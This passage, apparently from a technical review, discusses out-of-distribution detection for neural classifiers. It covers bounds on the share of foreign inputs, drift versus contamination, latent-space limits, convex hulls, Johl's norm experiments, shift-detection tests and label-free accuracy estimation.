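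The first row of the table still gives a lower bound on the share of OOD inputs. No detector can flag more than 100% of them, so the share is at least (flag rate − α) / (1 − α). Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proved that this bound holds for every detector. If it stays above zero after allowing for sampling error, the stream must contain something that the reference data do not. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of a 14% flag rate is about 1.1 points. Subtracting two standard errors from the flag rate lowers the bound from 9.5% to 7.2% (treating α as exactly known).

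Blanchard and colleagues proved that, for continuous data, no method can guarantee a matching upper bound below 100% on the share of OOD inputs without further assumptions, because OOD inputs can be arbitrarily hard to tell from familiar ones. A low flag rate therefore doesn't prove that a stream is free of OOD inputs.

The mean of a raw distance doesn't give even a lower bound on the OOD share, because raw distances have no maximum and a few extremely remote inputs could raise the mean by any amount. But unit-length vectors are at most 2 apart, so if their mean distance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the OOD share is at least 0.1/1.7, or about 6%.

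### What would make the share identifiable

Even a complete description of both the reference distribution and the stream may not determine what share of the stream is in-distribution. Suppose 80% of a stream looks exactly like the reference data and 20% looks foreign. The stream could be 80% in-distribution, but we would observe the same thing if it were 60% in-distribution and half of the 40% that is OOD looked exactly like the reference data.

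Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which means that the OOD distribution is not itself a mixture containing some of the in-distribution data. Sanderson and Scott (2013) point out in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* that this assumption holds whenever some in-distribution inputs fall in a region where OOD inputs never occur. For example, some handwritten 0s are so clear that nobody could mistake them for another digit.

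Such a region gives the share directly. If 10% of the reference inputs but only 8% of the stream fall in it, at most 80% of the stream can be in-distribution, so π is at least 20%. If OOD inputs never fall there, π is exactly 20%. The lower bound from the flag rate uses the same calculation, with the unflagged inputs as the region, which contains 86% of the stream and 95% of the reference data. One can search many regions for the lowest ratio, but small regions will sometimes have a low ratio by chance.

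The irreducibility assumption rules out the harmful case because it forbids OOD inputs that blend into the familiar ones. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, object that this condition requires a quantity that is usually unavailable, and that irreducibility is hard to check.

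Hirose and colleagues' alternative assumes that two features are independent among the inputs of one class. Applied to OOD inputs, the method takes each candidate share, removes the corresponding amount of reference data from the stream, and checks whether the two features are uncorrelated in what remains. The estimate is the share at which the correlation vanishes. They also provide a test of the independence assumption that needs no class labels. But a stream with several kinds of foreign input would usually violate the assumption, because features that are independent within each kind are generally not independent in the mixture.

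Outside knowledge can replace some of these assumptions. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues guarantee a detection rate for new classes when the user can supply an upper bound on the share. For example, if α = 5%, the flag rate is 14% and the share is known to be at most 20%, the flag-rate equation implies a detection rate of at least 50%.

### Drift or contamination

All these calculations assume that the behaviour of familiar inputs is known, but in practice it changes. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a nearest-neighbour detector in 96 combinations of network and data, covering images, text and scanned documents. A threshold set on training data to give a false-alarm rate of 0.10 gave a rate of 0.194 on new in-distribution inputs. Someone who trusted the 0.10 rate would conclude that at least 10.4% of these inputs were out-of-distribution,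 when none were.

The cause was a change in how much the latent vectors varied in each direction. Re-centring the reference data closed none of the gap, while correcting both the mean and the variance using known in-distribution data closed about 75% of it. Some of the excess probably comes from setting the threshold on training examples. Setting it on held-out data brought the rate back to 0.100, but held-out data collected before release can't correct for later drift.

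Balachandran proves that this difficulty has no general solution without labels. The proof compares two worlds, and can be illustrated with 1,000 inputs and a threshold that normally flags 10% of familiar inputs.

In the contaminated world, 900 inputs are familiar and 100 are foreign. The threshold flags 90 of the familiar inputs. The foreign inputs happen to have exactly the same spread of distances as those 90, so the threshold flags all 100 of them too, for a total of 190. In the drifting world, all 1,000 inputs are familiar, but the population has shifted slightly, so 190 now lie beyond the threshold, with the same spread of distances. The two streams of distances are identical, so no method that uses only the distances can distinguish the two worlds, however many inputs it collects.

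A detector must therefore choose which error to risk. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10% in the drifting world, it has to raise the threshold until it flags only 100 of the 190. In the contaminated world, the same threshold catches 100/190 of the foreign inputs, or 52.6%. In general, the detection rate that a method can guarantee under this constraint is at most

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α = 10%, this ceiling is 91.7% at a share of 1% and 69.0% at 5%.

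The drifted inputs are technically out-of-distribution too, since they no longer come from the training distribution. An operator will still want to treat a slightly noisier camera differently from a new kind of object, and distances alone can't always separate the two. But the theorem describes a worst case. Photographs of cats among chest X-rays, for example, would probably form their own cluster instead of blending into the tail of unusual X-rays.

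If we assume that at most a fraction π_max of the stream is foreign, we can still limit false alarms by giving up some detection. Balachandran sets the threshold so that it flags only a fraction α(1 − π_max) of the stream, less a margin for sampling error. Familiar inputs make up at least 1 − π_max of the stream, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed α even if every flagged input is familiar. In 1,695 test cases with noticeable drift, a version that estimates π_max from the stream had a mean false-alarm rate of 0.042 and a maximum of 0.075. Its median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labels achieved. The estimate relies on a condition that nobody can check without labels, while a fixed π_max relies on the operator being right about the limit.

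Letting the detector learn from the stream can make it perform worse. Some detectors keep a store of foreign-looking inputs and add the most foreign-looking members of each new batch. When a batch contains nothing foreign, they add familiar inputs, which then make similar familiar inputs look foreign. Where foreign inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were familiar. AUROC fell by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds.

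### When detection is learnable

Sorting single inputs is a different problem from estimating a share. A detector trained only on familiar data has to generalise to inputs it has no information about. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which assumptions make this possible.

OOD detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from the region that familiar inputs occupy. If familiar and OOD inputs merely don't overlap, they could still lie arbitrarily close together, and no finite sample of familiar data would be enough to locate the boundary between them.

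The learning rule accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any situation consistent with the training samples and the assumptions. Under the τ assumption, it accepts any input within τ of a training sample. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold τ, so the simplest distance measure has a theoretical justification if the assumed gap exists. It may need a very large number of samples. Covering a ball of radius 10τ in d dimensions takes at least 10^d samples, although data close to a low-dimensional surface need far fewer.

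The same rule also justifies the corpus residual, under a different assumption. If familiar inputs fill a convex region evenly enough to have a density, and OOD inputs lie outside it, the rule accepts everything inside the convex hull of the samples. Detection is again learnable, though no fixed number of samples is enough for every such distribution. This assumption tends to fail for classifiers, because training separates the classes into clusters with empty space between them. In the earlier four-point example, the unfamiliar point (2, 2) lay in such a gap. Using a separate hull for each class would raise its residual from 0 to 2.83, compared with 2 for the familiar point (7, 0).

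Garov and Chaudhuri expect a suitably trained network to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones in its latent space. Whether it separates them depends on what the training task required it to learn.

### Where the latent space is blind

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect them by Mahalanobis distance, but the AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' latent vectors lay almost entirely among the cats'. Changing the threshold, the choice of k or the scaling cannot recover a difference that the network has discarded.

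To see how common this is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave a simple linear classifier latent vectors labelled as familiar or foreign, labels that no real detector has. They tested this oracle on further vectors of both kinds. On the harder collections of foreign images, even the oracle mistook some for familiar ones. They count its remaining error (1 minus its AUROC) as error that no method based on these vectors can remove.

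That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only use a flat boundary. If foreign vectors surrounded the familiar ones, a flat boundary would fail, while distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore a reasonable estimate of the limit, but it does not prove that there is one.

Another part of the error comes from directions in which familiar and foreign inputs don't differ. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations over all directions. For familiar Gaussian data in d dimensions, it averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose a foreign input is off by 5 standard deviations in a single direction, which adds 25 to its squared distance on average. That increase is 5.6 standard deviations with 10 dimensions, which is easy to spot, but only 0.6 with 768 dimensions, which is within the normal variation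 of familiar inputs.

When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to help choose between 32 and 256 directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two transformer networks, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for one foreign collection were worse than the full set for others, so no one can choose them in advance without knowing what kind of foreign input to expect.

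They also tested several proposed remedies. Combining distance with the network's confidence helped some networks on texture images but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. If two images have the same latent vector, they also have the same class scores, so confidence adds no information. Training the network to be unsure about a sample of foreign images improved detection on most collections of new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on distorted images of familiar classes.

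Adding an "other" class worked only for foreign inputs that resembled that class's training examples. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.

A more exact model of the familiar data doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced one network's fitted covariance matrices with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved, even though the model described familiar vectors less and less well. Whether an input is more likely to be foreign depends on the ratio of its densities under foreign and familiar data, and familiar data provide only the second.

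Larger networks trained on broader data help because they learn more features. The largest one tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% oracle error on the hardest collection. One could measure distances in such a network instead of in the model under test, and dogs and cats would then probably lie apart. But that distance would be the same for every candidate model trained on the same data, so it couldn't help to choose between them.

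### Can training keep inputs apart?

Another reply is to train the network so that it can't merge different inputs. Many networks are built from layers of the form x + g(x), where g is the part that the layer learns. If training keeps g from stretching any distance by more than a factor c below 1, then for any two inputs x and x′ the layer's outputs y and y′ satisfy

(1 − c) × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖ ≤ (1 + c) × ‖x − x′‖

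The left-hand inequality prevents the layer from mapping two different inputs to the same point. With such layers, a dog that differs from every cat in the input must also differ from every cat in the output.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the lower factor is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so two inputs may end up a thousand times closer than they began. The guarantee also fails wherever the network reduces the number of dimensions. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, but the last hidden layer of a common network has 512, and no continuous map can keep all the inputs apart in so few dimensions.

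Even perfect distance preservation would only preserve how much images differ in their pixel values. Two photographs of the same cat, one shifted slightly, may differ more in their pixels than a cat and a dog in the same pose. A useful classifier has to discard some differences between inputs, and distance-preserving training limits how much it can discard. The method is therefore better suited to data in which distances already reflect meaningful differences, such as a few well-chosen measurements, than to raw images.

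### Why unfamiliar vectors are often short

Johl's latent norms depend on unfamiliar inputs having short vectors. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied each step of a plausible mechanism for this. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. After training, these matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the vectors of familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions. An unfamiliar input's vector lies partly in other directions, so the multiplication removes more of its length. The loss compounds across layers. If unfamiliar vectors lose a fifth of their length relative to familiar ones at each of five layers, they end up about a third as long.

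Kang and colleagues measured both effects in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. With stronger distortion, the vectors lined up less with the weight matrices and became shorter in the later layers. The remaining output comes largely from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. These were close to the best guess possible without looking at the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. Across eight data sets of images and text, outputs moved towards that guess as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data.

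They also proved a version of the result for simplified deep networks, in which training drives each weight matrix towards a single direction. An unfamiliar input produces an output close to zero if its vector has little component along that direction in any one layer.

The theorem covers only inputs of limited size. In a network with no added constants and the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), doubling every input value doubles every latent vector. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the outputs of wide ReLU networks approach straight lines along any direction away from the origin. An unusually large input can therefore have an unusually long vector, which would raise Johl's ratio instead of lowering it. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions among adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Their experiments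 mostly concern familiar classes in unfamiliar form, so they are weaker evidence about entirely new classes.

Shrinkage also helps explain why the corpus residual can fail. If C classes lie along perpendicular directions and all have vectors of length L, an equal mixture of them has length L/√C, which is about a third of L for ten classes. An unfamiliar input that resembles every class a little, and whose vector has shrunk by two thirds, can therefore lie inside the hull and have a residual of zero.

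### Why lying outside the hull says little

In high dimensions the hull has the opposite problem, because almost everything lies outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the earlier points only if they number more than about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

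The same is true of learned features. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, with a 512-unit latent layer, and measured the proportion of test vectors inside the hull of a million training vectors, using only a few randomly chosen coordinates. The proportion was 90% with 10 coordinates, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. A point inside the full hull must also be inside it on any subset of coordinates, so the proportion for all 512 can't be higher than for 30.

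Most of these test images are ordinary in-distribution images that the network classifies correctly. Being outside the hull is therefore almost useless for predicting whether an input is out-of-distribution or will be misclassified. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

A small corpus makes the hull even thinner. The hull of 1,000 vectors spans at most 999 dimensions, so it has no volume in a layer with 2,048 units. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull useless for this purpose when there are more dimensions than samples.

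Reducing the number of dimensions first may help. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that a small number of combined features, though not too small, can represent the data in its field. But the reduction can hide extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner of the cube lies outside the hull of all the others, but in the resulting pictures many corners appeared to lie between others.

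The distance to the hull can still be informative. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images lie outside the hull of the training images but fairly close to it. Shuffling the pixel values in both sets increases the distance by orders of magnitude. This shows that inputs outside the hull can lie at very different distances from it, but shuffled pixels are an easy case, and the result doesn't show that the distance would pick out a new class of object.

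## Experiments that vary the share of out-of-distribution samples

The average of a per-sample measure changes linearly with the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. The size and sign of the slope depend on the network and on the kind of unfamiliar input, so they can't be worked out by algebra alone. Johl examined both in two experiments, using the OOD share as a stand-in for the true degree of extrapolation, which nobody can observe directly.

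### Twos among zeros and ones

Johl trained the digit detector, a small convolutional network (a standard design for images), to identify the 1s among 12,000 images of 0s and 1s. Johl then tested it on sets with increasing shares of 2s. Each 2 replaced a 0, so 1s always made up half of a test set and 2s made up at most half. Johl ran the experiment 10 times.

Accuracy and AUROC fell as the share of 2s grew, but both stayed fairly high, and Johl thinks a practitioner might well still choose the model. The 2s lay between the two known clusters but generally closer to the 0s, which is the correct side. The average probability that the network assigned to its answers stayed high at every share, so it was no use as a warning, but the standard deviation of those probabilities did change with the share.

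The latent norm and its ratio to the validation norm both fell. The class-wise ratio fell similarly, which Johl attributes to the balanced classes. The direction-wise norm, which measures how far vectors stray from the plane of their class, rose as expected. The mean corpus residual fell, although one would expect a distance from known examples to rise.

Because the 2s replaced only 0s, these trends don't quite compare 2s with familiar digits in general. If m₀, m₁ and m₂ are a measure's averages for the three digits, the average over the test set is

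m = 0.5 × m₁ + (0.5 − π) × m₀ + π × m₂

and its slope is m₂ − m₀. Suppose the average squared length of the latent vectors is 1.4 for 0s, 0.6 for 1s and 1.0 for 2s. The 2s then match the average familiar digit, yet the overall average still falls from 1.0 to 0.8 once 2s have replaced all the 0s. Johl's plots do show the 2s near the centre of the latent space, so this is probably not the main reason for the fall, but it could make the fall look larger or smaller than it should.

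### Colon images in a lung classifier

For a more realistic test, Johl trained a network on 8,000 microscope images of lung tissue to tell cancerous from benign samples, then added growing shares of colon images to the test sets. The colon images also included both cancerous and benign samples, so the classes stayed balanced even when the test set was entirely colon tissue. This avoids the problem with the 2s. Johl again ran the experiment 10 times.

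The results largely matched those for the digits. Accuracy fell but stayed fairly high, the mean probability stayed high, and the latent norms, their ratios and the mean residual all fell. Only the direction-wise norm behaved differently. Johl suspects it failed because, in a larger layer, the direction in which a class varies least need not align with a single coordinate.

This failure matters because Johl designed the measures after looking at a plot of where the 2s fell. The digit experiment therefore shows only that the measures fit the case that inspired them, while the tissue experiment tests whether they work on other data. The latent norm ratio did, but the measure most closely tailored to the digits did not.

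*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a similar problem with OOD detectors that researchers tune on samples from one foreign data set and then test on other samples from the same set. This test rules out the possibility that the detector only memorised images, but the detector may have learned to recognise that data set rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. Holding out a whole foreign data set for testing avoids this problem. As the detectors became more elaborate, the usual score rose but the score on held-out data sets did not.

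### Why the residual fell

Johl attributes the falling residuals to the digits' positions in the latent space. The known digits were spread out along their axes, and SimplEx approximated the outlying ones with points closer to the middle of their cluster, which left a residual. The 2s started out near the centre, where mixtures of 0s and 1s can approximate them, as in the earlier four-point example. Their residuals were smaller and pointed in no consistent direction.

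SimplEx's search for the mixture may add to the effect. It starts with equal weights, so the first approximation is the average of the corpus, somewhere between the two classes. If the search stops early, the approximations stay too close to that average, and inputs near it get small residuals only because the search was incomplete. Using an exact solver would show how much of the fall is due to stopping early.

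When Crabbé and colleagues introduced SimplEx, they found that unfamiliar inputs had larger residuals in their tests. Their main example is a network that predicts whether a patient will die of prostate cancer. They trained it on a balanced subset of 42,000 American patients from a registry of 240,486, then mixed 100 new American patients with 100 British ones, who were generally older and at earlier clinical stages. They computed each patient's residual from an American corpus, sorted all 200 patients from the largest residual to the smallest, and measured how quickly British patients appeared in the list.

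The British patients tended to rank first. Over 10 runs, ranking by the residual identified them more reliably than two alternatives that approximate each patient by an average of the seven nearest corpus members. No method separated the two groups perfectly, because some American patients resemble British ones. The share of British patients was always 50%, so the test doesn't directly show how the share affects a data-set average. But if British patients have larger residuals on average, as the ranking suggests, the mean residual must rise with their share.

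Crabbé and colleagues ran two more tests of this kind. In one, they trained a network on all ten digits and tested it on 100 new digits mixed with 100 handwritten letters. In the other, they trained a network to forecast series in which each value tends to stay close to the previous one, while the out-of-distribution series tended to flip sign at every step. The residual was the best detector of the out-of-distribution series and did about as well as the nearest-neighbour alternatives on the letters.

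| Test | Units in the last hidden layer | Unfamiliar inputs | Their residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johl, digits 0 and 1 | 2 | 2s | smaller |
| Johl, lung tissue | more than 2 | colon tissue | smaller |
| Crabbé and colleagues, US patients | 50 | UK patients | larger |
| Crabbé and colleagues, ten digits | 50 | letters | larger |
| Crabbé and colleagues, time series | 100 | oscillating series | larger |

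The size of the layer can't be the whole explanation, since the residual also fell for colon tissue. The result depends on whether unfamiliar inputs lie between the known clusters or beyond them, which is easier to guess for some data than for others. British patients' levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, typically ranged from 8 to 21, compared with 5 to 11 for the Americans, and such high values may well have pushed their latent vectors outwards. But a network trained on only two classes of image may place an image that fits neither class between them.

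An analyst therefore can't assume that a larger mean residual indicates more extrapolation. Treating a shift in either direction as a warning would catch all five cases in the table, but it can fail when some unfamiliar inputs raise the mean and others lower it. If familiar inputs have a mean residual of 1.0, and two equally common kinds of unfamiliar input have means of 0.6 and 1.4, the overall mean stays at 1.0 whatever the share of out-of-distribution samples. Comparing the full distribution of residuals with the distribution for familiar inputs would reveal the change, because very small and very large values would both become more common.

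### Two tasks and no rival measures

Johl's experiments show only that the latent norms fell as the share of foreign images rose in two networks, each tested with one kind of foreign image. Repeating the experiments 10 times makes it less likely that the trend arose by chance, but every repeat used the same pair of data sets, so the repeats do not show whether the trend holds for other kinds of unfamiliar input. Both tasks have only two classes, and Johl leaves tasks with more classes, regression, text and tabular data to later work.

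Results from one network and one foreign data set often don't carry over to others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 OOD detectors on 56 image classifiers and four categories of foreign data. Detection was generally worst for foreign images that resembled the training classes. Among the other three categories, the particular pairing of classifier and detector accounted for 33% of the variation in AUROC, and the category of foreign data for less than 7%. A measure that works well with one classifier may therefore do poorly with another, even on the same images.

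Johl reports the results as plots, without slopes or detection rates, so a reader can see that a measure falls but can't calculate how large the OOD share must be before the fall stands out from ordinary variation. Johl also doesn't compare the new measures with nearest-neighbour distances or with distances between whole distributions, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and lists both comparisons as future work. These comparisons matter because almost any per-sample measure would move steadily as the OOD share changed, so measures should be judged by how much they move relative to their own noise.

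### When accuracy falls too

Accuracy also fell in both experiments. Someone with labels who knew that the detector scored 99% on familiar digits would notice a score of 94.5% without a distance measure. Distance could still help explain the drop, because sloppier 0s and 1s might lower accuracy as much as unfamiliar 2s. But sloppy digits could also have short latent vectors, and Johl didn't test whether the measures can distinguish the two causes.

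Accuracy can't be measured without labels, but a distance measure can, and it may need few inputs. The earlier detector is right on 99% of familiar digits and 90% of 2s. If 2s make up 10% of its inputs, accuracy falls only to 98.1%, and it takes about 920 labelled inputs for that drop to equal two standard errors. If the 2s have latent vectors half as long as those of familiar digits, and squared lengths have a standard deviation of half their mean, the same share of 2s lowers the mean squared length by 7.5%. That drop equals two standard errors with about 180 unlabelled inputs. The result depends entirely on the assumed lengths, but real experiments could easily report the same comparison.

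Like distance, the standard deviation of the network's probabilities needs no labels and changed with the OOD share in Johl's experiments. It also takes no extra work to compute. The new measures would have to outperform it to justify the additional work of storing a corpus and fitting mixtures.

### How many inputs it takes to notice

*Failing Loudly*, an older study by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), measured how often a statistical test detects that a set of unlabelled images differs from the validation data. Johl's plots do not show this rate. The study applied ten kinds of shift to handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Some shifts added noise or rotated images, and others removed images of one class. Most were tested with 10%, 50% or 100% of the images altered. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 images and had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

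Two methods did best. The output test takes the classifier's ten class probabilities and compares the distribution of each one with its distribution on validation images. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a stricter threshold because it runs ten tests at once. The other method computes MMD between vectors from an untrained network that compresses each image to 32 numbers. MMD requires a lot of computation for large samples, so Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 images.

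| Method | Share altered | 50 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | 10% | 24% | 44% | 54% | 66% |
| Output test | 50% | 52% | 68% | 72% | 85% |
| Output test | 100% | 61% | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| MMD | 10% | 21% | 31% | 44% | – |
| MMD | 50% | 41% | 57% | 60% | – |
| MMD | 100% | 44% | 70% | 78% | – |

The percentages are the proportions of shifts that each method detected. The output test detected about half of the shifts using 50 images when half the images were altered, but it needed 1,000 images to detect as many when a tenth were altered.

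A simple rule predicts roughly this result. If altered images differ from normal ones by Δ on some measure, a share π of them moves the mean by πΔ, while the standard error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of images. The number needed to detect the change is proportional to 1/π², so cutting the share to a fifth requires 25 times as many images. The close match is partly luck, since the table averages over very different shifts. By the same rule, detecting a share of 1% would take about 100,000 images.

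The 10% rows are also somewhat too optimistic. The averages include two combined shifts that were large whatever the listed share. One used test sets containing only one class, and the other always altered half the images and varied only how many images of one class were missing. With 500 or more images, the output test always detected both. Excluding these two shifts lowers its detection rate at a 10% share from 54% to 42.5% with 1,000 images, and from 66% to 57.5% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead when only a tenth of the data is unusual. That favours flag rates over data-set averages for small OOD shares, at least when the unusual inputs are far enough away to stand out individually.

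Later work also suggests that larger samples help detection. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025) scores out-of-distribution images by how far a batch's vectors would have to move to match those of the known classes, and it does best when it receives the entire test set as one batch. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a chest X-ray study in which larger artificial shifts were easier to detect.

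The output test's success is a problem for Johl's proposal because the test uses only the probabilities that a classifier already produces. It beat MMD at every share of altered images once the sample reached 200 images. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test corpus residuals or nearest-neighbour distances in the classifier's last hidden layer, so those measures might do even better. The test's success is nevertheless consistent with Johl's observation that the spread of the probabilities changes while their mean stays high. Both suggest that the useful information may lie in the distribution of the outputs rather than their average.

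With enough data, a sensitive test will detect shifts that do no harm and need no action. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a full turn and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits; the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

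To find out whether a shift is harmful, they trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then checked the original model's answers on the images that looked most clearly new. This required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample. A distance measure could be used in the same way to choose which inputs to label first, even where it can't replace accuracy.

None of these tests estimates the OOD share. In *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate it for a single new class and provide confidence intervals. They too need an extra assumption, about how the class distributions are related. Repeating Johl's experiments with such an estimator would allow a stricter test, which is whether the confidence interval contains the true share.

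### When the share changes the network

All the experiments so far kept the network fixed. Recent work studies test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled inputs it receives, so the OOD share also affects the network. Many of these models use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values by their mean and standard deviation over the current batch, so an image's latent vector depends on the other images in its batch. The average distances of familiar and foreign inputs therefore change with the OOD share, and the average distance over the whole batch need not change linearly with it.

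Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, varied the share of out-of-distribution images in each batch from 25% to 75%. The in-distribution images were heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. The out-of-distribution images had the same corruptions but showed new classes related to the known ones, such as garlic bread, which is related to the known class hot dog. They measured accuracy only on the in-distribution images, and used AUROC to measure how well the model's confidence separated the two groups.

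| Model | Accuracy at 25% / 50% / 75% foreign | AUROC at 25% / 50% / 75% foreign |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% / 18.2% / 18.2% | 0.435 / 0.435 / 0.435 |
| Tent | 7.2% / 5.6% / 4.0% | 0.452 / 0.427 / 0.392 |
| OSTTA | 40.1% / 38.3% / 35.0% | 0.438 / 0.430 / 0.419 |
| UniEnt | 36.7% / 35.5% / 32.4% | 0.472 / 0.501 / 0.536 |

The unadapted network gives the same results at every share of out-of-distribution samples because it processes each image independently. Tent adjusts the network to be more confident about every input, including out-of-distribution ones, and performs worse as their share grows. OSTTA skips inputs on which the network's confidence drops after an update, and loses about five points of accuracy. UniEnt uses the distance to each class's typical vector to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, then trains the network to be confident about the in-distribution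 inputs and unsure about the rest.

Li and Shelhamer write that all detection metrics get worse as the share of out-of-distribution samples rises, but UniEnt's AUROC improves from slightly below chance to slightly above it, perhaps because it has more such samples to learn from. This improvement has little practical value. Their results also depend on the type of network. A transformer that normalizes each image separately kept its accuracy between 53.7% and 55.6% at all three shares.

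They also let foreign images arrive in bursts, with one, two or three entirely foreign batches between familiar ones, and conclude that the models are much less sensitive to bursts than to mixed batches. For OSTTA and UniEnt, the numbers don't support this. Three foreign batches for every familiar one also make an overall share of 75%, and the two models then reach 35.1% and 32.5% accuracy, almost exactly what they reach with mixed batches. (Another method, SAR, did behave very differently in the two settings, with 26.3% accuracy in mixed batches and 13.9% in bursts at an overall share of 50%.)

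Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, report better stability with a distance-based rule. Their distance is the angle between each latent vector and the typical vector of the nearest class. For every batch, they choose a new threshold that splits the distances into the two tightest groups, and the model rejects the more distant group as foreign. When they varied the ratio of foreign to familiar images from 0.2 to 1 (17% to 50% out-of-distribution), a combined score for classifying familiar images and rejecting foreign ones stayed about the same.

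A threshold that changes with each batch suits a stream that always contains some foreign inputs, but it would work badly as an alarm. Splitting a batch into two groups produces a "foreign" group even when every input is familiar. If the distances in that batch followed a bell curve, the tightest split would fall in the middle, and the model would reject half of its familiar inputs. Lin and colleagues did not test foreign shares below 17%, although most batches in a monitoring system would normally fall in that range.

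## Experiments that compare distance with accuracy

A growing share of unfamiliar inputs matters mainly if the model does worse on them. To test whether it does, researchers run one fixed network on many labeled data sets and compare its accuracy on each set with the set's distance from the training data. If accuracy and distance correlate closely enough, researchers could use distance to estimate accuracy on unlabeled data, which they call label-free accuracy estimation.

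### A line fitted through thousands of test sets

Such an experiment needs far more labelled data sets than exist for most tasks. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made their own by altering copies of a labelled test set. For each copy, they kept the object in every image, replaced the background with a patch from another photograph, and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or a different brightness. An altered 7 is still a 7, so each copy kept the original labels. They made 3,000 copies of a set of handwritten digits and 1,600 copies of a set of photographs in 12 classes.

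They then computed the network's accuracy on each copy and the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances, between the copy's latent vectors and those of the training data. The rank correlation between the two was about −0.91 in both tasks. (It would be −1 if accuracy always fell as distance rose.) On the photographs, two other networks gave −0.942 and −0.947, as Deng and Zheng report in *Appendix for Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*

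A regression turns this pattern into an estimate. The simplest version fits a straight line through the copies:

estimated accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × distance

If the fitted line were 95 − 0.2 × distance, in percent, an unlabelled set at a distance of 100 would get an estimate of 75%. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network to make the estimate. Besides the distance, it received the mean latent vector of the data set and a compressed version of the covariance matrix. They tried both on five real data sets:

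| Test set | True accuracy | Line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS digits | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal photographs | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |

The line predicts the reverse of the true order of accuracy for the three photograph collections. The classifier did best on Caltech, which must have been the most distant of the three because the line slopes downwards. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's photographs show a prominent object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify but also very different from the training photographs. The neural network received more information than the distance, and had probably learned from some of the altered copies that images with plain backgrounds are easy to classify. Three collections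 are few, but they are the only unaltered photographs in the experiment.

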